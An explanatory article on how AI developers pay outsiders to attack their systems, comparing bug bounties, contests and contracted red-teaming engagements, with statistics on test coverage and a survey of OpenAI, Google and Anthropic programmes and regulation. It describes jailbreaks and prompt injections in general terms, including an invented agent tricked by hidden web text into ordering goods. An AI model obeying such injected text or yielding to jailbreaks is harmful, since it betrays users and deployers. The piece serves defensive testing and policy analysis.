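# AI Red Teaming and Bug Bounties: Choosing Between Contracted Experts and Open Pools of Testers

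## Two ways of paying outsiders to attack an AI system

AI red teaming means deliberately attacking an AI system, usually with its maker's agreement, to find out where it fails. Developers, the companies that build these systems, have staff who do this work, but they also pay outsiders for it, mainly through bug bounties and contracted engagements. A bug bounty is a standing or time-limited offer to pay for each finding that the developer accepts as valid. In a contracted engagement, the developer selects experts and pays them for agreed work based on a threat model, which is a written account of who might attack, what they want, what they can do and which harms matter.

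The term "red team" comes from computer security, where it means people who break into an organisation's network the way a real intruder would. The AI sense is looser. A 2023 US executive order, quoted in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), defined it as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", which would cover almost any organised search for flaws. Most people in the field mean something narrower. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, reported after the 2024 DEF CON, an annual hacker convention, that "AI red-teaming" had become shorthand for typing prompts at a language model and judging its responses. Attacking the model itself and the software around it counted as a different job, and CSET thinks neither kind of test can replace the other. Anyone buying "red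 teaming" should ask which kind the seller offers.

### The vocabulary

An invented bakery will do for examples. It puts a chatbot on its website and instructs it never to give away the shop's recipes.

A safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, and they add classifiers, which are separate models that screen inputs and outputs. The bakery's safeguard might be a filter that blocks any reply containing flour weights. A jailbreak is a method of getting past such measures, such as wording a request so that the chatbot reveals the rye recipe. A universal jailbreak is one method that works on most or all of the forbidden questions in a field, such as a single wording that gets the chatbot to reveal every recipe. A developer that wants to pay for a universal jailbreak has to replace "most or all" with a number. Anthropic's *Expanding our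 model safety bug bounty program* set the test as getting the model to answer a defined number of specific harmful questions.

In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker hides instructions in something an AI system will read while it works, and hopes the system will obey them. For example, a bakery's AI purchasing assistant might be comparing flour prices when it opens a web page containing hidden instructions to order four hundred sacks.

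The bakery is red teaming if it asks a retired food critic to spend a week trying to get recipes out of the chatbot. It is running a bug bounty if it puts a sign in the window offering $50 for each new way of getting a recipe. It is holding a contest, a time-limited competition with a prize pool, if it gives $500 to whoever gets the most recipes by closing time on Saturday.

### Four questions about any arrangement

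In its simplest form, a bounty is open to anyone who accepts the rules. Developers often run one through a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd, which hosts the programme, receives the reports and pays the testers. In a contracted engagement, the developer chooses the testers. Ahmad and colleagues describe three kinds of candidate: individuals with experience of adversarial testing or knowledge of a relevant field, academic groups, and organisations that sell red teaming as a service. The mix depends on the system. OpenAI gave priority to the natural sciences, cybersecurity and autonomous behaviour for GPT-4, and gave more weight to misinformation and biased pictures for the image generator DALL-E 3.

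The two arrangements differ most in what the developer pays for. A bounty tester who works for three weeks and finds nothing earns nothing, and the developer usually never learns about the work. Under a contract, the developer pays for the three weeks and can ask for a record of everything that failed. In contests, testers compete for shares of a fixed prize pool, awarded by rank or by number of successful attacks.

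The developer always decides which systems and which kinds of flaw are in scope. Within that scope, bounty testers choose targets where the reward seems likely to justify the effort, which may not be where the developer is most worried. In OpenAI's contracted campaigns, as Ahmad and colleagues describe them, internal staff set the initial priorities because they have seen the early test results, and the outside experts then refine or expand the list.

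Under both contracts, the results go mainly to the developer. OpenAI's security bounty rules on Bugcrowd require testers to keep a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorises its release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. Contracted testers typically hand over their prompts, the model's outputs and a risk rating for each, and the developer decides how much to publish. In a contest, the organiser also sees the results.

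These answers combine into five common arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who may take part | What the developer pays for | Who chooses the target | Who receives the results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | Each valid finding | The tester, within a published scope | The developer, often through a platform |
| Bounty by application | Applicants whom the developer accepts, and people it invites | Each valid finding | The developer names the goal; the tester picks the route | The developer, often through a platform |
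| Public contest | Anyone who signs up | Rank or number of successful attacks, from a prize pool | The organiser and its sponsors | The organiser, which may share them with sponsors |
| Private contest | Vetted testers, usually bound to secrecy | Rank or number of successful attacks, from a prize pool | The developer, with the organiser | The developer and the organiser, in confidence |
| Contracted engagement | Experts whom the developer or a testing firm selects | Time and agreed work | The developer, through a threat model that the experts can widen | The developer, as a written record |

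A bug bounty need not be open to everyone, though people often use the term that way. The choice of who may take part is separate from the choice to pay by result or by time. Anthropic's 2024 programme accepted only invited testers, some of them chosen from applicants, and paid them by result, with up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Piao, Woods and Li (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, studied the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 40% offered a bounty and that ten had programmes visible only to invited researchers. Contests can also be open or restricted. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, describes a firm that runs both public competitions for prize money and private ones for vetted testers who sign non-disclosure agreements. *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties*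 (2025) classifies programmes separately by compensation, participation and scope.

The table does not include an open pool paid by the hour, probably because the developer would be paying strangers for effort it cannot observe. Paying by result solves that problem because the developer can check whether an attack works. Selecting the testers also solves it, because the developer can rely on their reputations and a contract. A developer that lets anyone take part is therefore more or less committed to paying by result, whereas one that selects its testers can pay either way.

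Someone judging a finished test therefore can't learn much from its label about how it was run. "We ran a bug bounty" could describe a test by a handful of invited specialists or by several thousand hobbyists, and "outside experts tested the model" could be true whether or not anyone paid the experts for attacks that failed.

### From software bounties to model bounties

In 1983 the software company Hunter & Ready offered a Volkswagen Beetle to people who found a bug in its operating system. Netscape started a bounty for its web browser in 1995, and the US government announced its first, "Hack the Pentagon", in 2016. Twitter ran an AI bounty on algorithmic bias in 2021, and according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) most AI bounties up to then had dealt with fairness and bias. When OpenAI opened its first bounty in April 2023, SiliconANGLE (2023) reported rewards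 of $200 to $20,000 for security flaws and nothing for model safety issues such as jailbreaks. In August 2024 Anthropic opened an invite-only bounty on universal jailbreaks. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* (2024) reported that no technology company then had a formal process of paying for safety flaws in chatbot outputs. This appears to conflict with Anthropic's statement that it had already been running an invite-only bounty for model safety issues. Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 for a second round in May 2025, and opened a successor programme the same month. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, compared seven developers after that round began and listed only Anthropic as offering a bounty on universal jailbreaks. Google paid for several other kinds of attack on models, Meta restricted its bounty to privacy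 and security issues, and DeepSeek, xAI and Zhipu AI offered nothing. In March 2026 OpenAI (2026) added a public bounty for safety and abuse risks. It excludes jailbreaks, though the company runs private campaigns on some of them. Rewards for security flaws have kept growing, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reported new rates that November.

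### Why a model flaw differs from a software bug

The AI industry was slow to pay for jailbreaks, and cost was only part of the reason. A bounty works best when the tester can demonstrate a flaw, the developer can confirm it, and a fix removes it, and each of these is harder with AI models.

Flaws in a language model can be hard to demonstrate. Ordinary software mostly does the same thing when it gets the same input, but a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so one prompt can draw a refusal on one run and a forbidden answer on the next. If an attack succeeds on 2% of tries, and the tries are independent, a reviewer at the developer who replays it five times will see no successes about nine times in ten (0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90) and may reject the report. An attacker who runs the same prompt a hundred times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). According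 to CSET, the organisers of the main AI contest at DEF CON 2024 addressed this by requiring testers to prove that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs. Many developers would rather avoid the issue, and in the study by Piao and colleagues, five companies gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding some AI reports.

Repair is harder still. A programmer can normally fix a classic software vulnerability by finding and changing the faulty code, but a model often has no such code to change. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) notes that the developer may instead have to retrain the model, alter its architecture or redefine its purpose. OpenAI gave this difficulty as its reason for keeping model safety out of its security bounty, writing that such issues "are not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". When each payment removes one bug, a developer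 can keep paying until bugs become scarce. But if a tester can reword a known trick fifty times and none of the fifty reports leads to a repair, the developer is paying repeatedly for the same information. The usual secrecy also makes less sense, because testers normally keep quiet until a patch is out, and a model flaw may never be patched.

But developers no longer rely only on the model's own refusals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes layers of safeguards in training, deployment and monitoring after release. A developer can update a classifier outside the model without retraining the model, so a report of a jailbreak that got past the classifier can lead to a fairly specific change. A bounty on a classifier therefore makes more sense than a bounty on everything a chatbot might say.

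Flaws in a model's behaviour can be harder to judge than security breaches. Reading another customer's files is clearly a breach, but reasonable people will disagree about whether a model should explain how a lock works, and the answer may depend on how much detail it gives and whether a library book has the same information. CSET call the classification of harms "deeply subjective", and judges at the 2024 contest worked through the whole weekend assessing each report by hand. The organisers gave them a standard by counting as a flaw only behaviour that significantly violated the model card, the document setting out how the model should behave. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy.

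This last difference favours contracts when the aim is to find problems nobody anticipated. A bounty's rules must be written before reports come in, so they can miss some of the most useful findings. Outside testers of GPT-4o, a model that talks, found that it would sometimes start imitating the user's voice. A contract can cover such a discovery because the developer pays for the search itself, whereas a bounty tester's payment would have depended on a generous interpretation of the scope.

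How much this matters depends on the type of flaw. Piao and colleagues take the reasonable view that AI flaws are like other security flaws, since a command that leaks sensitive data is a vulnerability whether it exploits a database or a language model. The policies they collected partly fit that view. Companies that defined an AI flaw by the security goal it violated, such as preventing unauthorised access to data, accepted it in 91% of mentions, but only 3 of the 11 companies that mentioned jailbreaks accepted them. The counts are small, because only 48 of the 264 companies addressed AI flaws at all, but there is a wide gap between flaws that cause a breach and flaws that only produce unwanted text. Prompt injection was in scope in 10 of 14 mentions, probably because a hijacked agent can do either.

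## Deciding what the test must establish

A developer that pays outsiders to attack its system may want to find flaws it can fix, test for a list of threats, measure how hard a safeguard is to break, or give people outside the company some assurance. One test rarely does all of these well, so the developer should choose the test's main purpose before defining its scope or setting a price.

If the purpose is to find flaws to fix, a bounty is usually the better choice. The developer wants as many serious, repairable flaws as it can get for its money and has little reason to care who looked or for how long. It pays no rewards for failed searches, and an open pool brings in people whose methods its own staff may never have seen. The developer still has to confirm and repair what they report, so a bounty suits data leaks better than offensive poems, which are harder to confirm and repair.

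Covering a list of threats calls for a contract. Suppose the bakery's threat model has twelve entries. A bounty might bring in thirty reports about two of them and none about the other ten, and the bakery couldn't tell whether those ten were safe or just untested. Under a contract, it can assign each entry to someone with the right background and ask for a written account of everything that person tried, including failed attempts.

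A test can measure how hard a safeguard is to break by recording, for example, the hours of skilled work before the first success or the share of attempts that succeed. Both measures need a record of failures. A contract can require one, and a contest or a bounty by application can come close to providing one if the testers use accounts that the developer monitors. An open bounty on a public product provides a poor record because the developer can't easily tell testers from customers. The size of an unclaimed reward does give a rough measure of difficulty. If an offer of $25,000 goes unclaimed for a year, breaking the safeguard may well take more than $25,000 worth of skilled time. But the people who could do it may also have been busy, unaware of the offer, or in touch with a buyer offering more.

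Measuring how often attacks succeed also conflicts with fixing the flaws they expose. If a developer patches each flaw as soon as testers report it, the attempts are spread over several slightly different systems, and the overall success rate doesn't describe any one of them. To measure that rate, the developer has to leave the system unchanged until the test is over.

Assurance is for people who have no reason to take the developer's word, such as regulators and customers. They will want to know who chose the testers, what the testers could see and whether they were free to publish bad news. A contract with an independent evaluator can satisfy them on these points. An ordinary contract may not, since the developer can pick a lenient firm, write a narrow threat model and keep the report private. An open bounty has the advantage that the developer can't hand-pick friendly testers, but the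 developer still decides which reports count, and outsiders don't see the ones it rejects.

### The arithmetic of search

Suppose each tester who looks for a particular flaw has probability p of finding it. If N testers look independently, they all miss it with probability (1 − p)ᴺ, so at least one finds it with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ.

A hundred testers with a 1% chance each will find the flaw 63% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). Five experts with a 20% chance each will find it 67% of the time (1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 0.67). Reaching 95% would take 299 of the weaker testers or 14 of the experts. On these numbers, one expert is worth about 22 of the weaker testers, but neither kind of pool is better in principle.

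Adding testers doesn't help if none of them has the needed expertise. If recognising a flaw takes a working knowledge of virology and nobody in the pool has it, p is zero, and the formula gives zero for any N. Ten thousand such testers can make a model produce a great deal of text about viruses, but they can't tell a sound laboratory protocol from one that only looks plausible, so none of them will know whether they have found a flaw.

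Most open pools contain people of mixed skill. If a thousand people join and ten of them are experts who each have a 20% chance of finding the flaw, the pool has an 89% chance of finding it, even if the other 990 contribute nothing. With only two experts, the chance is 36%. A developer that opens a bounty on a specialised threat is therefore betting that enough specialists will join. This makes most sense when the developer doesn't know who the specialists are, since it could simply hire ten of them if it could name them.

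### Where testers choose to look

The formula assumes that every tester looks for the flaw and that their chances of finding it are independent. Neither assumption holds in a real bounty. Testers choose their own targets, so not all of them look for the flaw. They also read the same forums and try the same published tricks, so a hundred of them may be closer to ten independent testers than to a hundred. Ten testers who each have a 1% chance of finding the flaw would find it only about 10% of the time.

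Suppose the bakery offers $500 for a way to get a recipe out of the chatbot and $2,000 for a way to hijack the purchasing assistant, and pays only the first person to report each flaw. An evening's work gives a tester a 10% chance of success against the chatbot and a 0.5% chance against the assistant. The first tester expects $50 from the chatbot and $10 from the assistant, so picks the chatbot. Later testers share the chatbot's expected reward, so with n testers on it each expects 500 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ)/n dollars. That is still $10.15 with 49 testers but $9.95 with 50, so the fiftieth tester is the first who would do better by testing the assistant.

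A pool of 49 would therefore find the chatbot flaw 99% of the time and never find the assistant flaw. If all 49 had tried the assistant, they would have had a 22% chance of finding the flaw that could leave the bakery with 400 unwanted sacks of flour. Few testers work this out on paper, but anyone who makes a living from bounties has a sense of it. N in the formula must be the number of people who tried a given target, which can be far below the number who signed up.

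The best evidence on how bounty pools behave comes from ordinary software. In *Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow*, Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2017) tested the programmers' saying in their title against data from 35 bounty programmes on HackerOne. The number of flaws found grew roughly as the number of testers to the power 1.10, so twice as many testers went with about 2.14 times as many flaws.

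Their explanation starts with the individual tester. Each has particular skills, tools and habits, quickly finds the flaws these are good at exposing, and then slows down. Rewards rise for later finds, but the tester's odds of making another find fall faster. If each further find were half as likely as the last and paid 50% more, the expected reward would shrink by a quarter every time. A sensible tester soon leaves for a newly launched programme that still has easy flaws. Meanwhile, a newcomer with different habits starts afresh on the system the first tester left. Many different testers therefore tend to find more flaws than a few persistent testers do.

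Maillart and colleagues had no data on effort, so they could not compare ten people working one week each with one person working ten weeks. Programmes with more bugs may also attract more testers, which would explain part of the relationship. Because the exponent of 1.10 is close to 1, it is safer to conclude that the number of bugs found grows roughly in proportion to the number of testers, with little sign of the diminishing returns one might expect.

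The finding is also useful to a developer that prefers contracts. Five experts from different fields working a week each will often do better than one expert working five weeks, provided that a week is long enough to learn the system. A week may be too short for a universal jailbreak, because one method has to work across a whole field of questions and a tester may need weeks of failed attempts to build it. A few persistent testers could do better at that task than the software data suggest.

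*On Bounties and Boffins* (Trail of Bits, 2019) discusses three proposals for keeping good bounty testers: restricting the programme to invited testers, raising the price with each valid report, and giving talented researchers grants even if they find nothing. The firm thinks a company that does all this might as well hire consultants to audit its code. Trail of Bits sells such audits, so it has an interest in saying this, but it's hard to disagree, because a grant that a tester keeps after finding nothing is payment for time.

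### What a clean result is worth

Sometimes testers find nothing, as in Anthropic's 2024 bounty on its jailbreak classifiers, where nobody produced a universal jailbreak. Such a result is some evidence of safety, and there is a simple way to work out how much.

If each trial succeeds with probability p, the chance that n independent trials all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that makes this chance 5%, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 trials without a success, the success rate is probably below 1%, and lowering the bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 such trials. Maillart and colleagues similarly argue that the number of tests needed to expose a software flaw is inversely proportional to how often it causes the software to fail.

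A 1% bound on the success rate can still leave a high chance that someone succeeds when many attackers try. If 300 testers have failed and the true rate is right at the bound, there is a 95% chance that at least one of 300 equally skilled attackers will get through, because the bound is the rate at which 300 people would all fail only 5% of the time. That is the pessimistic end of the range. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely would put the chance at about half. But to be 95% confident that the next 300 attackers have less than a 10% chance of any success, a developer would need about 8,500 failed trials, or roughly 28 for every attacker. No contracted engagement has that many experts, and few bounties attract that many serious testers.

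Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that the testers are as skilled as the attackers. If only ten of the 300 testers had the expertise to succeed, only those ten trials are evidence about experts, and the bound on an expert's success rate is about 26%. The other 290 failures show that people without the expertise can't succeed, which the developer probably already knew.

The effort each tester spends matters just as much. Suppose sixty testers each spend five hours and fail. If every hour has the same chance of success, 300 hours without a success put that chance below about 1%, but an attacker who spends 200 hours could still have an 87% chance of breaking in (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87). The risk may be even higher if it takes forty hours to understand the system well enough to attack it. In that case none of the sixty testers could have succeeded, and their failures give the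 developer almost no information about what a patient attacker could do. Paying by result makes short attempts more likely, because testers who see no early progress have a strong reason to leave.

The number of real attempts, n, can also be hard to know. If 500 people join a bounty and no one files a valid report, the developer could claim 500 failures and a bound of 0.6%. If only 40 of them made a real attempt, the bound is about 7%. Some may also have succeeded and kept the method for themselves. A developer with logs can at least count the attempts, although fifty rewordings of one prompt are closer to one trial than to fifty. If a bounty has received few or no reports for a year, the testers may have moved on to something newer, as Maillart and colleagues would predict.

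A clean result after repairs is also weaker evidence that few flaws remain in a model than in ordinary software. In ordinary software, longer gaps between reports suggest that few bugs are left, because each repair removes a noticeable share of them. Fixing fifty of a program's sixty bugs leaves only ten. But if a model has ten thousand variants of one weakness, training it to refuse fifty leaves 99.5% of them in place, and retraining may introduce others. The gaps between reports could still grow because testers got bored.

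A better check is to bring back testers of the same skill after the repair, give them the same time and access, and compare how long they take to break the system. If their first success took ten hours before the fix and takes eleven afterward, the fix blocked one example but left the weakness in place. If they still haven't succeeded after two hundred hours, the developer has probably changed something more general. This comparison is much easier to arrange under a contract, because the developer can ask particular people to come back and pay them whether or not they succeed.

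### What governments ask for when the purpose is assurance

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a new Illinois law and the White House accord of September 2026 all call for developers to get some kind of outside check. A bounty can't replace that check under any of the three, though the EU code gives bounties a minor role.

CSET explain that the EU code is a voluntary tool that helps companies comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The code's safety chapter is for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Companies that sign must have independent external evaluators assess their models for systemic risk, meaning harm on a very large scale, such as help with biological weapons. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarizes the exceptions: a company can skip this if its model is already proven comparably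 safe or if it can't secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. The evaluators must have relevant expertise and follow security protocols. They get adequate access, which, unlike the access most bounty testers get, can include a model's internal activations and a version with the fewest safety measures.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) places bounties after release. It lists "providing bug bounties" as one of eleven example ways to monitor a model on the market, along with user feedback and watching public forums. A separate paragraph requires signatories, including those that run a bounty, to give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. This requirement doesn't apply if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference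 model.

The code also protects evaluators, which matters for assurance. A signatory may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after learning of the findings, which is under half the 90 days that OpenAI's security bounty aims for. Signatories must also give the AI Office, the EU body that receives their safety reports, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Random samples show the reader ordinary attempts as well as memorable ones, while bounty testers submit only what they think will earn money.

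HackerOne's *The EU's GPAI Code of Practice Highlights A Security-Centered Approach to AI* goes further, claiming that red teaming, vulnerability disclosure and bounties "are no longer optional for advanced AI systems". HackerOne makes money by hosting bounties, and the monitoring clause doesn't support the claim, because it offers bounties as an example. The company has a somewhat better case on security. ASIS International's *Requirements General Purpose AI Providers* lists competitive bug bounties among the code's assurance measures, along with external reviews and red teaming, but signatories may use alternatives that achieve the same objective.

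A developer could perhaps design one programme to serve both purposes. The code lets signatories choose evaluators by application under published criteria, so an application-based bounty might satisfy the access clause if it admitted qualified, independent people and gave them the required access. Paying them per finding would not strengthen the legal case.

Illinois has stricter financial rules in its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), whose audit duty applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. From 2028, each must hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make any payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's results. The audit provisions don't mention bounties, but because a bounty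 makes payment depend on results, this rule seems to prevent developers from using one to pay for the audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that California and New York have similar laws but don't require an independent audit.

The Illinois audit also differs from red teaming. Each developer must publish a framework describing, among other things, how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and whether its precautions against them work. The auditor then checks whether the developer complied and whether its internal controls are adequate. If the bakery were subject to the law, the auditor would check whether it had tested the chatbot as promised, and could finish the audit without asking the chatbot for the rye recipe. The auditor can see unredacted documents, and the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report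 within 30 days of receiving it. A bounty could serve as evidence, because a developer must say how far third-party evaluators took part in its risk assessments. The Act doesn't define "third-party evaluators", so some developers may count their bounty testers.

The White House accord is less demanding and not binding. Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a one-page document with four layers of controls. According to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", who will assess whether its controls, monitoring and detection operate as intended. The evaluator reports to an independent committee of the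 company's board. The four layers don't mention bounties.

As Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, the accord sets up no common auditor and specifies no single testing method, and the companies are to work out standards among themselves. A signatory could hire a firm to attack its models for six months or to read its policies for a week, and plausibly call either an independent assessment. A bounty would be harder to describe that way, because testers who attack a chatbot from outside can show that it gave a forbidden answer, but they usually can't tell whether the company's monitoring detected this or whether anyone acted on the alert. An evaluator with access to the company's records can check both, and could use the bounty reports to choose which alerts to look up.

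## Defining a finding that earns payment

Testers usually read a bounty's rules before they choose a target, so the rules affect what they find as well as what they earn. The bakery's sign offers $50 for each new way of getting a recipe out of the chatbot. One customer gets a rye recipe with the wrong amount of salt, another gets a recipe that the shop already prints on its flour bags, and a third gets a correct, unpublished recipe once but can't get it again. The bakery can't tell from the sign whether it owes any of them $50.

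A program that pays for findings has to decide in advance which harms qualify, what evidence testers must provide, how reliably a flaw must recur, whether it must be new, how much damage it must be able to cause, and whether a fix must exist. Each condition makes reports easier to judge but also gives testers a reason to ignore some real flaws.

### Which harms count

OpenAI announced its Safety Bug Bounty on 25 March 2026. Much of it concerns agents, which are AI systems that act for a user, such as by browsing the web. OpenAI pays when an attacker's text hijacks someone else's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak that person's sensitive information. It also pays when one of its agents performs a disallowed action on OpenAI's website at scale. Other harmful actions by agents can qualify if the report indicates "plausible and material harm". Testers can also earn rewards for exposing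 OpenAI's proprietary information, including details of its models' reasoning, and for getting around account controls such as bans.

General jailbreaks earn nothing, and Google has also taken this position since it started paying for flaws in generative AI. Its original rules (Google, 2023) covered a prompt injection that the victim can't see and that changes the victim's account, but not a jailbreak in the tester's own session. If a customer gets a bakery's chatbot to write a rude poem, only that customer sees it, whereas hidden text that makes the bakery's purchasing assistant order flour costs the bakery money.

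This distinction works less well for dangerous knowledge, because the person who gets instructions for a weapon isn't the person the weapon would hurt. OpenAI handles part of that problem in a private programme, and in July it raised the programme's reward for a universal jailbreak on biology to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026).

Under Google's newer rules, from October 2025, whether a prompt injection earns payment depends on what the injected text causes, not on the technique alone. SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* lists prompt injections among the things Google won't pay for, but OODA Loop's *Google's AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives a prompt injection that makes Google Home unlock a door as an example of a qualifying bug. Longpre and colleagues clear up most of this discrepancy by explaining that Google defines four categories of prompt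 attack and pays for three, sending content violations to a separate channel.

The October rules also cover attacks that leak sensitive information, steal a model's parameters, or persistently manipulate a victim's AI environment. Google pays most for attacks on flagship products such as Search, so testers have less reason to look for the same kinds of flaws in minor products.

### What counts as evidence

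A reviewer may need a lot of detail to replay an attack. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and incidents, and found forms ranging from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd page to 53 at MITRE ATLAS, a security project that collects AI incidents. Most forms recorded little about the model beyond its name. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version and the access route, because a model can behave differently on a website and inside another company's product.

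A video may not be enough either. In Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, staff describe failing to reproduce behaviour from well-written reports with clear screen recordings. Closely related models can respond differently, and a flaw can disappear and return as Google adjusts the model. When an attempt fails, staff can't tell whether the report is wrong, they are making a mistake or they should keep trying.

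Asking for more proof can put testers at legal risk. If a model produces sexual images of children, a tester who saves the output and submits it may be committing a crime. Only one of the 12 systems had guidance on this.

A single bad output doesn't show how many attempts came before it. Suppose the bakery's chatbot leaks a recipe on 1% of all requests, however they are worded. A tester who tries 500 different prompts once each should expect about five leaks. He could submit five screenshots and describe five clever attacks, even though "hello" would produce a leak just as often. He has found a real flaw, but it is the 1% leak rate rather than anything specific to his five prompts, so filtering out those prompts would barely reduce it.

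He could test whether one of the five prompts has a special effect by running it another 20 times. If it has none, the chance of five or more leaks in those runs is less than one in 500,000. The runs have to be new, because he picked the prompt for having worked the first time.

Sometimes one output is enough evidence. If a chatbot prints another customer's address, it has leaked that address, whatever it does on later runs. A single output is good evidence that something can happen, but it doesn't reliably show how often it happens or whether a particular prompt caused it.

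*To Err is AI*, by Sean McGregor and colleagues, describes how the organisers of the 2024 DEF CON contest dealt with this problem. They asked testers attacking the language model OLMo for statistical proof. Such a rule moves part of the reviewer's work to the tester, who must run enough trials to establish a pattern before claiming a reward.

### The 50% rule

OpenAI requires an agent hijack to work at least half the time. Its announcement states this threshold only for hijacking and data theft by prompt injection, though some accounts of the programme apply it to every report.

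The rule makes findings much easier to check. If an attack works half the time, a reviewer who replays it five times has a 97% chance of seeing it work. But OpenAI doesn't specify the number of trials in its announcement, and that number matters for attacks near the threshold. If a tester must show five successes in ten runs, an attack that works 40% of the time passes 37% of the time, and one that works 60% of the time fails 17% of the time. With 100 runs and 50 successes required, the 40% attack would pass less than 3% of the time.

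An attack can also be dangerous without being reliable. If an attacker puts hidden text on a page that 10,000 agents visit and it hijacks 2% of them, 200 people are affected, yet the attack falls far below OpenAI's threshold. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls the threshold much too high because some flaws could do serious damage even if they worked only once.

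The post also quotes a softer rule from the programme, under which OpenAI accepts "partial or probabilistic exploits" if the result is still high impact and the tester shows that the success wasn't a fluke. That seems more sensible than a fixed 50%, but it's unclear how the two rules fit together, so a tester may not know whether an attack that works 20% of the time is worth a week of work. A developer could avoid this problem by setting the required success rate according to the harm, low for an attack that empties a bank account and high for one that changes the language of a menu.

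### New, harmful and repairable

Bounties normally pay only the first person to report a flaw. With ordinary software, a reviewer can often tell when two reports concern the same faulty code. Google's staff found no equally clear test for jailbreaks. If one tester disguises a request as a play and another disguises it as a film script, they may have found one weakness or two. Google gave this as a reason for excluding jailbreaks, along with the difficulty of assessing how they affect users and the possibility that their number is infinite.

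A finding can also fail to be new because people could get the same result without the model. Google's rules (2023) ruled out harms that people could already cause with other tools, such as getting an answer that is available online. OpenAI similarly excludes jailbreaks that return information a search engine would easily find. Such a rule would exclude the bakery example's recipe on the flour bag. The rule is harder to apply when the model arranges 40 public facts into a usable plan that isn't itself online. Judging what the arrangement adds takes someone who knows the subject.

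Proof of harm raises an ethical problem, because the most convincing demonstration would be to hurt someone. ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty* reports that testers may use only their own test accounts as victims. A tester can therefore show that hidden text makes an agent forward private email from one of these accounts to another. A reviewer still has to judge whether the attack would work on a stranger with different settings and habits, which is presumably why OpenAI asks for plausible harm rather than actual harm.

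The requirement that a flaw be fixable may exclude more findings than any other condition. OpenAI says in the announcement that a flaw outside its listed categories may qualify if it provides a direct path to user harm and comes with "actionable, discrete remediation steps". According to ITPro, the programme's rules apply a similar test more widely. OpenAI must be able to address the issue through clear steps, because the company wants to pay for bug fixes and not for general product improvements.

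Requiring testers to suggest a repair makes sense for a team that has to hand each report to an engineer. An engineer may need only a few days to make an agent ask before it emails a new address. Making the agent less gullible would take a research programme, but gullibility may be the more serious flaw. The rule also favours testers who can guess how the product works inside, since they see it only from outside. A developer could instead ask testers to demonstrate the flaw and let its own engineers decide whether a repair exists. It would then have to pay for some flaws it can't remove, which is reasonable if knowing about them would change how it deploys the product.

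### Six rewards

OpenAI's public payout record is short. Quinn's *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty* reported that Bugcrowd showed two rewards, averaging $500, a few days after launch. The Effective Altruism Forum post counted six rewards in total when it appeared, and an average of $250 over the previous three months. Since $250 is also the minimum, every reward in that period was presumably $250. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* gives the maximum as $7,500.

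The later figures come from one post and probably date from before 9 July 2026, because it still lists the biology reward as $25,000. The post also dates the safety bounty to July 2025. That can't be right for the public programme, which OpenAI announced eight months later and Quinn described as a few days old.

If the programme was about three months old at the time, it was paying roughly two rewards a month. OpenAI's security bounty had paid 417 rewards in about three years, or nearly 12 a month, but it covers ordinary security flaws, which testers have much more practice at finding.

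According to the post, the most likely explanation is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust. Other possibilities are that too few testers know about the programme, or that OpenAI is interpreting the rules narrowly to save money. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish which reports it accepts or why it rejects the others.

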